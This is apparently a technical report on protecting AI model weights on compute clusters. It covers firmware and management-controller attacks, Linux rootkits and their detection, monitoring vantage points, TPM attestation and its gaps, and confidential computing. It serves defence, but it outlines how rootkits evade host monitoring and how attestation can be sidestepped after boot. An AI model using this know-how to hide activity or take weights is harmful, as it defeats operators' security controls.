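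CISA's notice does not say who exploited the flaw or why. The Ars Technica report *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* quotes Eclypsium's researchers on what the attackers could have done, such as implanting code in the controller, where it would survive a reinstallation. The case therefore confirms that attackers have exploited a management controller, but not that they persisted in one.

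iLOBleed is such a case. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* recounts how the Iranian security company Amnpardaz, investigating incidents from 2020 onwards, found malicious code in the management controllers of HP servers. The code survived reinstallation of the operating system. When administrators tried to update the controller's firmware, it showed them a fake update that appeared to succeed. The attackers then used it to wipe the servers' disks, again and again, which seems a strange use for a tool so well suited to spying.

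Amnpardaz thought the cost of the attack pointed to an advanced group, but getting in may have been easier than that suggests. According to Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, four years earlier HP had patched the flaw the attackers used, but the victims hadn't installed the patch.

A previous customer may also have tampered with the firmware on a server that a laboratory rents whole. In 2019, Eclypsium showed that firmware it had planted in a cloud company's servers remained after a machine passed to a new customer. The laboratory therefore has to trust how the cloud company cleans its machines between customers.

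Supermicro's boards show how hard firmware checks are to get right. A researcher at Nvidia found that an attacker could bypass the signature check on the controller's firmware updates. Supermicro issued a patch, but SecurityWeek reports that the security company Binarly found a way around it. Binarly told Ars Technica that the affected machines include servers in AI data centres.

TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that in August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen further flaws in controllers from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others, and found 86,000 controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. A well-run AI cluster would not expose its controllers this way, but each controller is also connected to its own host, so an intruder with root on the host may be able to reach the controller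 from there. TechSpot reports advice that includes blocking that connection and giving each controller an isolated network, so that an intruder can't use one captured controller to attack the others.

### Keeping hidden code out

For rootkits like VoidLink's, Elastic recommends Secure Boot, signed kernel modules, kernel lockdown and restrictions on eBPF. These protect different layers, so an attacker has an obvious alternative if the operator enables only one.

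A kernel that enforces module signing loads only modules signed with a key it trusts. This would block VoidLink's kernel module, whatever driver it was disguised as. On GPU hosts, the accelerator driver is itself a set of kernel modules, so it needs signatures too. An operator who compiles and signs the driver on each host may leave the signing key there, and an intruder with root could use it to sign a rootkit. Signing the driver once, on a separate build system, is safer.

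Kernel lockdown, part of Linux since version 5.4, blocks various ways that root could change the running kernel. On recent kernels it also prevents eBPF programs from writing into other programs' memory, which VoidLink's eBPF rootkit has to do. A stricter mode also stops root from reading the kernel's memory, but it breaks many tracing tools, including some that security teams rely on. The ordinary mode is probably the better choice for most training clusters.

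The operator can't turn eBPF off if the cluster's own monitoring depends on it. A better approach is to let only named programs load eBPF code. Elastic also suggests a kernel setting for systems that don't need eBPF for debugging, but it only stops ordinary users from loading eBPF programs. The setting is worth having because it puts some kernel flaws out of their reach, but it does little against a rootkit run by an attacker who already has root.

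All these restrictions limit what root can do, so they help against an attacker who has become root without taking over the kernel. They would still have applied to someone who used Copy Fail, for example. An attacker with a flaw that allows writing directly to the kernel's memory can bypass them, because the kernel enforces them. They also don't stop user-mode rootkits, which need no access to the kernel.

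Verified boot, which on servers usually means Secure Boot, protects the start of the boot process. The firmware checks the bootloader's signature before running it, and the bootloader checks the kernel, so a modified bootloader like RayInitiator's should fail to start. Measured boot instead records what started, for use in attestation. Secure Boot does not normally check the rest of the system disk, where VoidLink's startup entries would be. Some operators protect that too, using a read-only system image whose contents the kernel verifies as it reads them.

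Secure Boot also relies on firmware that hasn't been tampered with, so newer servers have a hardware root of trust, a component that checks the firmware before it runs. The HP servers that iLOBleed infected had no root of trust for their management controllers. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* warns that even the next generation, which had one, could be vulnerable if an attacker managed to install an older version of the firmware. A good check therefore also has to reject genuine firmware that is out of date.

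### Rebuilding hosts

When prevention fails, rebuilding a host can remove an intruder nobody has noticed. Many large clusters can automatically wipe a host and reinstall its system from a standard image. An operator who does this to every host on a schedule, perhaps during planned stops in a training run, limits how long most hidden code can last. The image has to come from a build system that an intruder on the cluster can't alter, or the rebuild could install the intruder's code on every host. The operator should also replace credentials at the same time.

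Clusters often rebuild hosts by starting them over the network, which has its own risks. *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) describes a flaw in EDK2, the code on which nearly all the big manufacturers base their server firmware. The flaw lets an attacker run malicious code while a server starts, but only with certain network-boot set-ups, and the attacker has to tailor the attack to the hardware. Harper says home users have little to worry about, but an AI data centre that rebuilds its hosts this way should check whether its set-up is vulnerable and install the manufacturer's patch.

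The operator has to rewrite the firmware separately. An infected controller's report that the rewrite succeeded can't be trusted, because malware can fake updates, as iLOBleed did. The reliable options are to write the firmware chips directly with separate equipment or to replace the board. If that took an hour per host, a cluster of 2,000 hosts would take one technician about a working year. Few operators will do this routinely, so they will reserve it for machines they have reason to suspect.

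## What can monitoring still see once the kernel is compromised?

Operators identify suspect hosts mainly through monitoring, and most monitoring begins with an agent, a security program that runs on the host and reports to a central team. The agent gets its lists of running programs, files on disk and open network connections from the kernel. An intruder who controls the kernel can change these lists before the agent receives them, so an agent that is working correctly may still report a compromised machine as clean.

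Agents that use eBPF have the same weakness, because an intruder who fully controls the kernel can control them too. *HyBIS* (2016), a paper on protecting Windows virtual machines, argues more generally that security tools working at the operating-system level "cannot be trusted in case of rootkit infection".

Monitoring agents can still help detect an intruder who has compromised the kernel. Falsifying everything the kernel reports is difficult, and most rootkits don't manage it. Agents also get accurate information until the intruder takes over the kernel, so they may record the break-in.

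### What rootkits leave behind

A kernel records the same fact in several places for different purposes. For instance, it keeps one record of a loaded module to show administrators, and others to manage the module's memory and trace its errors. A rootkit that deletes its module from the first record often remains in the others. Its author could try to remove it from all of them, but each extra change to a running kernel could crash the machine.

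Even tools on the infected machine can exploit this. Junnila (2020), a master's thesis at the University of Oulu, tested five detection tools for Linux. The best pair was AIDE, which checks files for changes, and LKRG, which checks the running kernel. Openwall (2020), which develops LKRG, reports that together they caught 14 of the 15 rootkits tested. All five tools missed the remaining one, which records keystrokes and does little to conceal its presence.

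That is a better result than the central argument would predict, but it probably overstates how well the tools work. A state agency preparing for one target would presumably test its rootkit against the detection tools that target runs. Other studies are also less encouraging. *The Hidden Threat*, an analysis of 21 Linux rootkits, found the standard detection tools limited. Landauer, Alton and colleagues (2025) write in *Trace of the Times* that the study showed no single tool could reliably detect the various types of rootkit.

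Antivirus software that recognises known files does worse. Elastic submitted ten publicly available Linux rootkits to VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. On average, about 30 of 66 engines flagged each rootkit. After Elastic made a trivial change that didn't affect how the rootkits behaved, the average fell to 18. These rootkits were well known, so a laboratory should expect little from the engines against one written specifically to attack it.

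Elastic recommends watching for the installation instead. An uncompromised kernel can log every module it loads, with a warning if the module is unsigned or was built outside the official kernel. If a logged module is missing from the live system's module list, it may be hidden. On GPU hosts, the accelerator driver can trigger the same warnings, so the operator needs a list of expected modules.

Crashes can also be a sign of a rootkit. Nine of the 35 open-source rootkits in a study by Roland Nagy crashed while loading. But large training runs stop so often for ordinary reasons that an engineer may restart the machine without investigating. Engineers should at least save the kernel's log before restarting.

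All of this depends on sending the records off the host quickly. VoidLink has plugins that delete traces from logs, but they can't reach a copy that another server has already received unless the intruder breaks into that server too.

### Where else to watch from

An operator can also monitor a host from places its kernel doesn't control, but each has blind spots and depends on something else working properly.

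| Vantage point | What it sees | What it relies on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on the host | Programs, files, logins and connections, in detail | The host's kernel | Whatever a rootkit hides |
| Hypervisor | A virtual machine's memory and processor state | The hypervisor and a correct reading of raw memory | Accelerator memory, and hosts that run no virtual machines |
| Network processor | The host's traffic and, with suitable software, its main memory | Its own software and a correct reading of raw memory | The contents of accelerator memory |
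| Management controller | Power, temperature, restarts and hardware faults | Its own firmware | Almost everything the software does |
| Memory snapshot taken from outside | All of main memory at one moment | The method of capture | Earlier and later activity, and accelerator memory |
| Network switches | Who communicates with whom, when and how much | The switches | Activity within a host, and the contents of encrypted traffic |
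| Logs on other machines | What the host reported before the takeover | The log server | Anything the host never reported or reported falsely |

The network processor is the most promising of these for AI clusters because many of their hosts already have one. It is a small computer on the network card with its own processor and memory. *SADRA* (2026) gives Amazon's Nitro and Nvidia's BlueField as examples of deployed systems that keep security functions out of reach of the host's software.

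Nvidia sells a monitoring service for BlueField called DOCA Argus. According to Nvidia's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, it reads selected parts of the host's main memory directly, with no agent on the host. It uses these to identify which programs and libraries are running, which files they have open and which connections they have made. It can then compare this activity with an established profile, since containers started from the same image should behave similarly. This approach suits a training cluster well because thousands of hosts run the same job from one image, so a host with an extra program should stand out.

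An agent can request a list of programs from the kernel, but a monitor reading memory from outside gets only raw bytes and has to know how the kernel arranges them. Researchers call this difficulty the semantic gap. The arrangement changes between kernel versions, so Nvidia gives DOCA Argus a memory map for the exact kernel on the host. The monitor no longer relies on what the kernel reports, but it still relies on the kernel's data being at the locations given in the map.

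The management controller is just as physically separate, but it records far less. Its records can reveal an unexplained restart or firmware update, but an intruder may have compromised the controller too, as iLOBleed showed.

A rootkit can't hide a host's traffic from the network switches that carry it, though switches can't show what happens inside the host. If a switch carries a connection missing from the host's own list, something on the host is hiding it. This comparison would have worked against the part of VoidLink that conceals connections. Switches are also valuable on training clusters because much of the traffic between hosts bypasses the kernel's networking code for speed, so a monitoring agent on the host can observe little of it even when the machine is clean.

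### Comparing the inside view with the outside view

Comparing a host's list of connections with a switch's record is an example of cross-view detection. The investigator collects two accounts of the same thing, one through the suspect system and one from elsewhere, and looks for differences. A rootkit that hides a program from the administrator creates such a difference because the program must still exist somewhere to run.

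In *RealmEye*, Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that runs outside a virtual machine against Diamorphine, a widely used open-source rootkit. They used the rootkit to hide a program running inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine's own tools stopped listing the program, but the monitor, which read the kernel's data directly, still found its name and process number. On a clean machine, the monitor's list and the tools' list matched exactly. A second check tested whether the table that directs system calls still pointed to the kernel's own code, and it correctly identified the two entries that Diamorphine had changed.

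*Detecting hidden kernel modules in memory snapshots* (Nagy, 2025) reports the largest recent test. Nagy infected virtual machines with 55 rootkits, 35 of them open-source projects and 20 from VirusTotal's collection of suspected malware. The machines ran 27 versions of the Linux kernel. Nagy saved each machine's memory from outside the machine and searched it for kernel modules in up to seven separate records, depending on the kernel version. This method found all 55 rootkits. An existing check in Volatility, a standard program for examining memory, compares only two of those records and found 23.

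Most of the rootkits counted as found had deleted themselves from some records but not others, and the mismatch revealed them. At least four had left the records alone and hidden by changing the information the kernel returned to other programs. Nagy's list of modules included these but didn't mark them as suspicious, so an analyst would still have had to pick them out.

In one such case, the list had 63 modules. Only four had been built outside the official kernel, and three of those were part of the virtual machine software. The fourth had functions whose names suggested hiding programs and connections. An analyst could perhaps find such a module on one host in an afternoon, but not on thousands of hosts. A simpler way to catch this type of module would be to save the list that the live machine gives its administrator and compare it with the snapshot's list.

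Nagy tested only rootkits that load a kernel module and try to hide it. The method can't find an eBPF rootkit, which has no module, or a rootkit that removes its module from all seven records, though none of the 55 did that. Every snapshot came from an infected machine, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the method would raise across a clean cluster.

Taking the snapshot is harder outside a laboratory. Nagy's virtual machine software could save the whole memory with one command. Copying a physical training host's memory from outside the host requires a network processor or similar hardware, and the memory keeps changing during the copy. A capture program could run on the host instead, but it would rely on the suspect kernel.

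Confidential computing makes outside inspection harder still. It is designed to stop the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's memory, but this also stops the hypervisor from looking for rootkits there. Qu and colleagues warn that an intruder who gets into a confidential virtual machine over the network could steal model weights while hidden by the same protection. They propose putting the monitor in the small trusted program that manages confidential virtual machines on Arm processors. The monitor can also schedule its own scans, so a malicious hypervisor can't warn the intruder to clean up first.

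The idea is sound, but Qu and colleagues tested it with one rootkit on a simulated processor, because no commercial hardware with this Arm feature was available. A comparable research system, 00SEVen, exists for AMD processors, but they knew of no public equivalent for Intel processors. An operator who turns on confidential computing today should assume that it reduces what the security team can see.

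### The contents of accelerator memory

Most of these methods examine main memory, so they miss most of a model job's data, which is in the accelerators' own memory. *CRIUgpu* (2025) describes a tool that pauses a GPU job and saves everything needed to resume it. GPU memory made up more than 80% of the saved data for every model tested, and often more than 90% for larger ones such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

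Investigators have few tools for examining GPU memory. Bowen, Case and colleagues (2024), in *A step in a new direction*, studied the traces that Nvidia's driver leaves in main memory and built software that uses them to show which programs have used the GPU. Earlier research had shown that malware can store parts of itself in GPU memory, which ordinary memory analysis does not examine, but Bowen and colleagues found no current work on detecting it. Nvidia's list of what DOCA Argus reports about accelerators includes the make and model, the programs using each one and how busy it is, but not the contents of its memory.

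This blind spot hinders rootkit detection less than it hinders finding out what an intruder did with the weights. Code that falsifies the kernel's output has to run on the host's main processor, so some of it has to be in main memory. But investigators who want to know what happened to the weights may be able to establish only that an unexpected program used an accelerator, not what it read there.

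Even that much is useful on a training host, because a single job normally occupies all the accelerators and the operator knows which programs belong to it. Any other program using an accelerator warrants immediate investigation. Copying weights out of an accelerator is harder to judge because the job also does this whenever it saves a checkpoint. But checkpoints follow a schedule, so a large transfer at another time would be unusual.

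### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose that a laboratory has 20,000 hosts and an intruder has compromised one of them. Its detector catches 99% of compromised hosts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. One scan of the cluster gives:

19,999 clean hosts × 0.1% ≈ 20 false alarms

1 compromised host × 99% ≈ 1 correct alarm

1 ÷ (1 + 20) ≈ 5%

Only about 5% of the alarms from this highly accurate detector are correct, because compromised hosts are so rare that a tiny error rate among the clean ones produces most of the alarms. If the errors are random and the laboratory scans every day, the security team will investigate about 7,300 clean hosts a year.

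Landauer and colleagues ran into the same problem in practice. Their detector times how long the kernel takes to list files, because a rootkit that filters the list slows the process down. They tested the detector on a rootkit they had written, under five conditions, including a heavily loaded machine. With equal numbers of clean and infected samples, it achieved an F1 score of 98.7%, which combines the share of infections caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

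They then gave the detector the samples in chronological order, and it compared each with the previous 50, as a live system would. It caught every change between clean and infected periods and passed 97% of the samples where nothing had changed, but only 28% of its alarms were right. The reported percentages imply nine correct alarms and 23 false ones. The error rate on normal samples was roughly 3% in both tests, and the main difference was that real changes were rare in the second.

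Nine changes among several hundred samples is still a far higher rate than a real cluster would have. With a 3% error rate, 20,000 hosts would produce about 600 false alarms per scan. The detector also has to catch the rootkit early, because it keeps updating its baseline, and after 50 infected samples the baseline is the infected state. Changes in load also affected the timings, which would make the method awkward to use on a research cluster where jobs start and stop all day. It might work better on a long training run, where the load is steady.

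The 99% detector is still useful despite its false alarms. An alarm raises the chance that a host is the compromised one from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 21. The operator can take the 21 flagged hosts out of service, save their memory and reinstall them, since they are only about a tenth of one per cent of the cluster. Doing this every day would be a nuisance, and it would leave any infected firmware in place, but it takes much less work than 21 full investigations.

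A second check helps even more if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the team takes memory snapshots of the 21 hosts and applies a test with the same error rates. It would clear nearly all the false alarms, and a host that failed both tests would be compromised about 98% of the time. This calculation assumes the two tests fail independently. If an unusual driver version causes the same error in both, the second test won't correct the first. A switch's traffic records and a memory snapshot are therefore a better pair than two agents that get their data from the same kernel.

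Operators can also reduce false alarms by watching for things that should never happen. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes honeypots, decoys that no legitimate job or employee has any reason to touch. For example, an operator could place fake storage credentials on each host and have the storage system raise an alarm if anyone tries them. The storage system would detect the attempt even if the host's kernel hid it. An intruder who never touches the decoy raises no alarm, so operators still need other monitoring.

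### What RAND asks for

RAND calls for automated anomaly detection and manual monitoring of sensitive interactions with the weights at SL3. It also calls for frequent compromise assessments, in which specialists look for signs that an intruder is already inside, and frequent comparisons with a "gold image", a record of how a correctly configured system should look.

Comparing a host's files with a gold image suits training clusters, where operators already build hosts from standard images. But a program running on the suspect host reads those files through the suspect kernel, so the comparison is only as reliable as that kernel. It is safer to restart the host from a clean system and examine its disk from there, or to have another machine read the disk. Even then, the comparison covers only the disk. Copy Fail changed programs in memory while leaving their files intact, so an operator aiming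 for SL3 should check memory as well.

At SL4, where the attackers are leading state institutions, RAND no longer accepts software assurances at the most critical points. It calls for hardware to protect the monitoring logs, a comprehensive system to search those logs for anomalies, and ongoing checks for compromise on every device with access. For instance, a host could send its logs to a device that physically can't alter or delete earlier entries, so an intruder with full control of the host could only add new ones.

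Once an intruder controls the kernel, new log entries from that host may be worthless even in protected storage, because they may be false when they are written. An SL4 system therefore also needs records from outside the host, such as those from switches, storage systems and network processors, and must protect them just as carefully.

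## What does attestation prove about a server, and what does it leave open?

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software a machine started with. It gives an operator some information about a host even when the operator can't trust the host's kernel. A separate server, the verifier, compares this evidence with what the machine should have started, and the operator can withhold the weights' keys from any host that doesn't match. This works well against tampered boot software and machines outside the cluster, but much less well against an intruder who takes over the kernel after a clean start.

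### How a server measures its own start

Attestation depends on hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Engineers say they "measure" a piece of software when they take its fingerprint.

Each boot stage measures the next before running it. In an example from *RFC 9334*, a reference document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), start-up code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the kernel. Many servers add a stage in which a small piece of start-up code first measures the rest of the firmware.

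Nothing measures the start-up code itself, which is called the root of trust. Manufacturers make this code very hard to change, and the operator has to rely on their assurance that it is sound.

The measurements usually go to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own protected storage. Birkholz and colleagues note that a TPM depends on other components to collect the measurements and send them to it. Unlike Secure Boot, measured boot doesn't block anything and leaves the decision to the verifier.

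### Why a later stage cannot erase an earlier one

The TPM keeps the results in registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only submit a measurement, which the chip combines with the existing value. 3mdeb (2020), a firmware company, describes the rule:

new value = hash(old value joined to measurement)

Suppose that a register starts at zero and a server has three stages to measure:

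R1 = hash(0 joined to firmware measurement)

R2 = hash(R1 joined to bootloader measurement)

R3 = hash(R2 joined to kernel measurement)

Now suppose an intruder has replaced the bootloader. The firmware measures the replacement before running it, so the register already holds a wrong R2 when the malicious bootloader starts. The bootloader can then load an altered kernel and submit the measurement of the genuine one. But the chip calculates R3 from the wrong R2, so R3 is wrong too. To correct it, the bootloader would have to find a false measurement that happens to produce the right R3. With a modern 256-bit hash, that would take about 2²⁵⁶ guesses, which no computer could ever make.

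The bootloader can't set the register back to zero without a restart, after which the firmware measures the bootloader again. Arthur and Challener write in *Platform Configuration Registers* that the calculation works in only one direction, so nobody can remove a measurement.

The server also keeps a log of what it measured, because a single final value wouldn't show which component had changed. An intruder could edit this log, but the verifier can recompute the final value from it and check the result against the register.

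### Proving that a report is new

When the verifier requests a report, the TPM signs the register values with a private key that stays inside the chip. The verifier checks the signature and compares the values with the expected ones.

An intruder could try to save a report from a clean start and resend it after tampering with the host. To prevent this, the verifier sends a new random number with each request and the TPM includes it in what it signs, so an old report contains the wrong number. According to the IETF draft specification *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), the number lets the verifier determine that the host produced the evidence for the current check.

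Birkholz and colleagues warn that a host may have generated the measurements in an attestation report long before it signed them. For example, on the fortieth day of a training run, a host can sign a new report whose measurements date from the first minute.

### Releasing keys only to hosts that pass

A developer can use attestation to control which hosts can decrypt the weights. The storage system holds only encrypted weights, and a separate key service holds the key. When a host starts, it requests the key, responds to the verifier's challenge and receives the key only if its measurements match. Birkholz and colleagues list protecting a machine-learning model among their standard uses of attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends the same arrangement for running models, with a key service that permits decryption only inside an attested environment.

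With ordinary encryption at rest, a thief who steals a training job's credentials can decrypt the files. If the key is released only to hosts that pass attestation, the thief gets only encrypted files unless they also control an approved host. A host with a tampered bootloader would fail attestation and never receive the key.

The key service also has to encrypt its reply so that only the attested host can read it. Otherwise, an intruder could pass along a genuine host's report and collect the key on a different machine.

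In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard of this kind called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure, where the developer has only a contract to protect the weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the receiving machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The machine's processor and, where required, its GPU then produce evidence that ties the challenge to a measurement of the running software and to an encryption key for that launch. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, the certificates have not been revoked and the evidence is fresh, then encrypts the weights' key for that launch only.

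OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Microsoft and Google. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected software together in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public test cases also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. An outsider can therefore confirm that the logic works as written, but has to trust OPAQUE's hardware results or repeat the test on real machines. Pogorelec adds that a signature can be valid even if an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip, which researchers have shown to be possible with physical access.

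### When a clean host is taken over

In a hypothetical case, a host starts at 9:00 with approved software. At 9:05 it passes attestation and receives the key. At 10:05 an intruder uses a flaw like Copy Fail to take over the kernel. At 10:10 the verifier sends a new random number, the TPM returns a correctly signed report with all the expected values, and the host passes again.

The TPM is working correctly. The host did start with approved software, and the exploit didn't change what had started, so the registers hold the same values as before. The report is still true, but it doesn't cover the past hour. The intruder can read the key and the decrypted weights, unless confidential computing prevents the kernel from reading them.

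Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces a report. Spina, Warner and colleagues call this the "attestation gap" in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (2026), a draft from the American research organisation MITRE and two companies. They warn that a system can pass a boot-time check and later acquire a rootkit or start sending out data without that check detecting either.

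The gap is a particular problem for weights because a thief needs access only until one copy of the model is complete. A training host can run for weeks between restarts, so the thief might never touch the boot process. A spy who wants to watch a company for years, however, has to keep access through restarts, and may have to alter something that measured boot covers.

### Measuring a host while it runs

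One response is to keep measuring after the kernel has started. Linux can do this with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which also provides the appraisal feature that would have blocked programs altered by Copy Fail. IMA can measure each program or library as the host loads it and send the result to the TPM. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes Keylime, an open-source system that collects these measurements from many machines and issues a revocation notice when a machine is no longer in a trusted state.

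This can catch an intruder who runs an unapproved program before taking over the kernel, because the kernel measures the program before running it and the intruder can't remove the measurement from the TPM afterwards. However, *TPM-Attest* (2026) points out that IMA measures files when they are loaded but doesn't measure later changes in memory. An intruder who takes over a program that is already running may therefore add nothing to the record. Once the intruder controls the kernel, the kernel can no longer be trusted to measure anything. *PRA-TLS* also cites an experimental study of Keylime and IMA that found five weaknesses attackers could use to escape detection.

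A second method checks the kernel itself. Spina and colleagues propose comparing important kernel tables and the list of loaded modules with expected values, every 60 seconds by default. They admit that these basic checks miss some ways of redirecting the kernel, and they require suppliers to disclose such gaps. *PDRIMA* (2025), a research design for Arm processors, also repeats its measurements at set intervals but covers only the parts of memory that should stay constant. Much of a kernel's memory changes constantly in normal use, so it has no single correct fingerprint. Checking this changing memory means testing whether the kernel's records are consistent with one another, which is closer to searching memory snapshots for hidden modules than to measured boot.

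Where the check runs also matters. Birkholz and colleagues say that measured software should not be able to tamper with whatever measures it. The MITRE draft allows the component that judges the evidence to run at a higher privilege level than the kernel, but it also allows eBPF programs to gather the evidence, and an intruder in the kernel can control those programs. An operator worried about rootkits should require evidence to be collected from outside the kernel, even though this is harder to build.

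### How often to check

Asking for the boot measurements more often achieves almost nothing, because they don't change until the next restart. Repeating a runtime check is more useful, since it limits how long a detectable intruder can work undisturbed. Whether 60 seconds is short enough depends on where the data is going. For a 2-terabyte model, which is 16,000 gigabits:

16,000 gigabits ÷ 400 gigabits per second = 40 seconds over a fast link inside the cluster

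16,000 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, over a slower link to the outside

An intruder on a host that can read the whole model could therefore copy it to another machine in the cluster between two checks. Sending it out of the building over the slower link would take long enough for about 26 more checks. Any of these might interrupt the transfer, if they can detect the intruder at all.

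Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. A cluster of 20,000 hosts that checks each one every minute makes 28.8 million checks a day. If one check in a million fails by mistake, about 29 healthy hosts fail daily. Spina and colleagues recommend revoking a failed machine's access immediately and deploying a replacement, which could interrupt a training cluster about 29 times a day. As with other alarms, the operator should usually confirm the failure by a different method before cutting off the host, and should cut it off at once only when the evidence is strong.

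An intruder might also try to block the reports. The MITRE draft treats a host as failed if it sends no report for twice the normal interval, so blocking reports gains the intruder little more than a minute.

### Short-lived keys and scheduled restarts

Spina and colleagues want a host to lose its keys when it fails a check, and they write that the workload then "effectively becomes inert". That claim is reasonable for a service that must keep requesting data, but too optimistic for a host that already has the decrypted weights in memory, because withdrawing the key doesn't remove them.

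Expiry works better for credentials than for decryption keys. A storage system can reject a credential after a few minutes, and the MITRE draft suggests a maximum life of two to three times the interval between checks. But anyone who has copied a decryption key can use it indefinitely on files encrypted with it. Changing the key for each checkpoint is still worthwhile, because a stolen key then opens only one checkpoint. However, a new key can't protect the final checkpoint if a thief has already taken both that checkpoint and its key.

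Scheduled restarts work well with measured boot because if an intruder has altered the kernel or bootloader to survive a restart, the host will fail the next attestation. The MITRE draft requires a full new check after every restart, with no trust carried over. Restarting all hosts weekly for twelve weeks would cost about $1.15 million, using the earlier illustrative figure of $96,000 for each round, and less if the operator used planned stops.

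If a server restarts daily, an intruder who gets in an hour after a restart still has 23 hours until the next one. If the operator hasn't fixed the flaw that let the intruder in, the intruder may also be able to use it again after each restart. Restarts are therefore more useful against long-term spying than against quick theft.

### Keeping expected values current

The verifier can only assess a host if someone has supplied the expected values. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* shows the boot log of a single Ubuntu machine, with 136 entries that affect the register values. According to the documentation of systemd, the software that starts most Linux systems, boot settings also affect these values, so a harmless change to one line can alter the result.

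A cluster with three server models, three permitted firmware versions for each, and two permitted kernels has 18 correct combinations before anyone changes a setting. During an update, some hosts run the old software and some the new. The study cited in *PRA-TLS* found that unexpected system updates made healthy machines fail.

*Measured Boot*, part of the documentation for the open-source firmware project coreboot, describes putting data that changes from one start to the next in a separate register, so that engineers can calculate the values of the other registers in advance. The operator should calculate them on the system that builds the software and give them to the verifier before the update reaches any host. If the operator instead accepts whatever the updated hosts report as the new standard, and one of those hosts is compromised, the verifier will approve the intruder's software.

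Access to the list of expected values also needs protection. Spina and colleagues propose that the platform's supplier set the values for the kernel and monitoring software and that customers' administrators be unable to override them, which would stop a malicious administrator from approving a modified kernel. They also warn that a tampered verifier could sign false passes with full authority. An intruder who controls the verifier doesn't need to defeat measured boot on any host.

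### What a matching measurement leaves out

A match confirms that a host started the approved software, but that software can still have serious flaws. Every kernel vulnerable to Copy Fail could have passed attestation for nine years. Once a flaw is known, the operator can remove the old kernel from the approved list, but unpatched hosts will then lose access to the weights, perhaps during a training run. The MITRE draft requires minimum firmware versions but leaves checks against public lists of vulnerable software optional. Operators should require those checks for hosts that handle weights and allow a short, fixed period for patching.

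A report on the main processor's boot process may not cover the firmware in network cards, drives, management controllers and accelerators. When the operator requires GPU attestation, the MITRE draft requires each accelerator to produce its own report, and a host with eight accelerators fails if any one of them fails.

File measurement works best on compiled programs, and Spina and colleagues warn that it may miss scripts that a job loads or generates while running. Most AI work uses Python, so an operator can measure the Python interpreter correctly and still not know what code it is executing. The weights are too large to measure conveniently at every start, so the draft relies on encryption that reveals any alteration when the host decrypts them. This protects the model from tampering but not from being copied.

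### What the SL5 draft requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes requirements for protecting weights from the most capable states. The preliminary draft, from a non-profit task force that works with engineers at leading AI laboratories, assigns much of that protection to the accelerator instead of the host.

Under the draft, each accelerator that handles protected weights would have a unique identity key from the factory, in storage that the host can't read. It would have to prove its identity and configuration before receiving sensitive data, and accelerators would authenticate one another without relying on the host. The chip would measure its own boot process, sign the results and reject any firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even if an intruder had full control of the host. Laboratories would also test a sample of accelerators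 before accepting delivery, to confirm they produce valid attestation and refuse unsigned firmware. The draft leaves boot checks for other parts of the server to existing government frameworks and the laboratory's own policies.

The draft also requires accelerators to check the signature on all code before running it, including the small programs that perform individual calculations. This reduces the gap after start-up, because an intruder in the host's kernel couldn't simply send the accelerator a new program. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that the intruder might still run approved programs in a harmful order, and suggest that the firmware verify the sequence.

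The draft's only sentence on continuous attestation tells organisations to implement it with tamper-evident logs. The draft sets no interval, doesn't list what to measure on a running machine and doesn't specify what should happen after a failure. Some of this can reasonably wait, because the draft starts by design with requirements that take years to meet. But if accelerators are to report what they are running as well as how they started, laboratories have to ask for that sooner, while manufacturers are still designing the chips.

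## Can confidential computing protect weights from a compromised host?

Confidential computing can protect weights from an intruder who controls the host's kernel. The processor encrypts the memory of the virtual machine that holds the weights, using a key that the host's software never holds. This protects only against software outside the virtual machine, so an intruder who takes over the kernel inside it can still read the weights.

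### Taking the host out of the trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. On an ordinary host, that includes the kernel, the hypervisor, the drivers and everyone with administrator access.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are the main ways to shorten that list on server processors. Both protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's data before sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back. The host's kernel still decides when the virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, but it can't read the data in that memory. The hardware also detects attempts by the host to corrupt or rearrange the data, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the hardware disables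 debugging features that could otherwise let the kernel pause a program and inspect it.

Confidential computing removes the host's kernel and administrators from the trusted computing base for secrecy. The processor, its firmware, the manufacturer's signing keys and all the software inside the protected virtual machine remain in it. For AI work, so do the accelerators and their firmware. The host can still switch off the virtual machine, so confidential computing does not protect a training run from interruption.

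### Where the weights are decrypted

Suppose a storage system holds encrypted weights and a host has Nvidia accelerators in confidential mode. Programs on the host fetch the encrypted files and pass them into a protected virtual machine, but cannot read them. The virtual machine proves by attestation that it started the approved software. It then receives the key and decrypts the weights in its protected memory, which is the first place where they exist in usable form.

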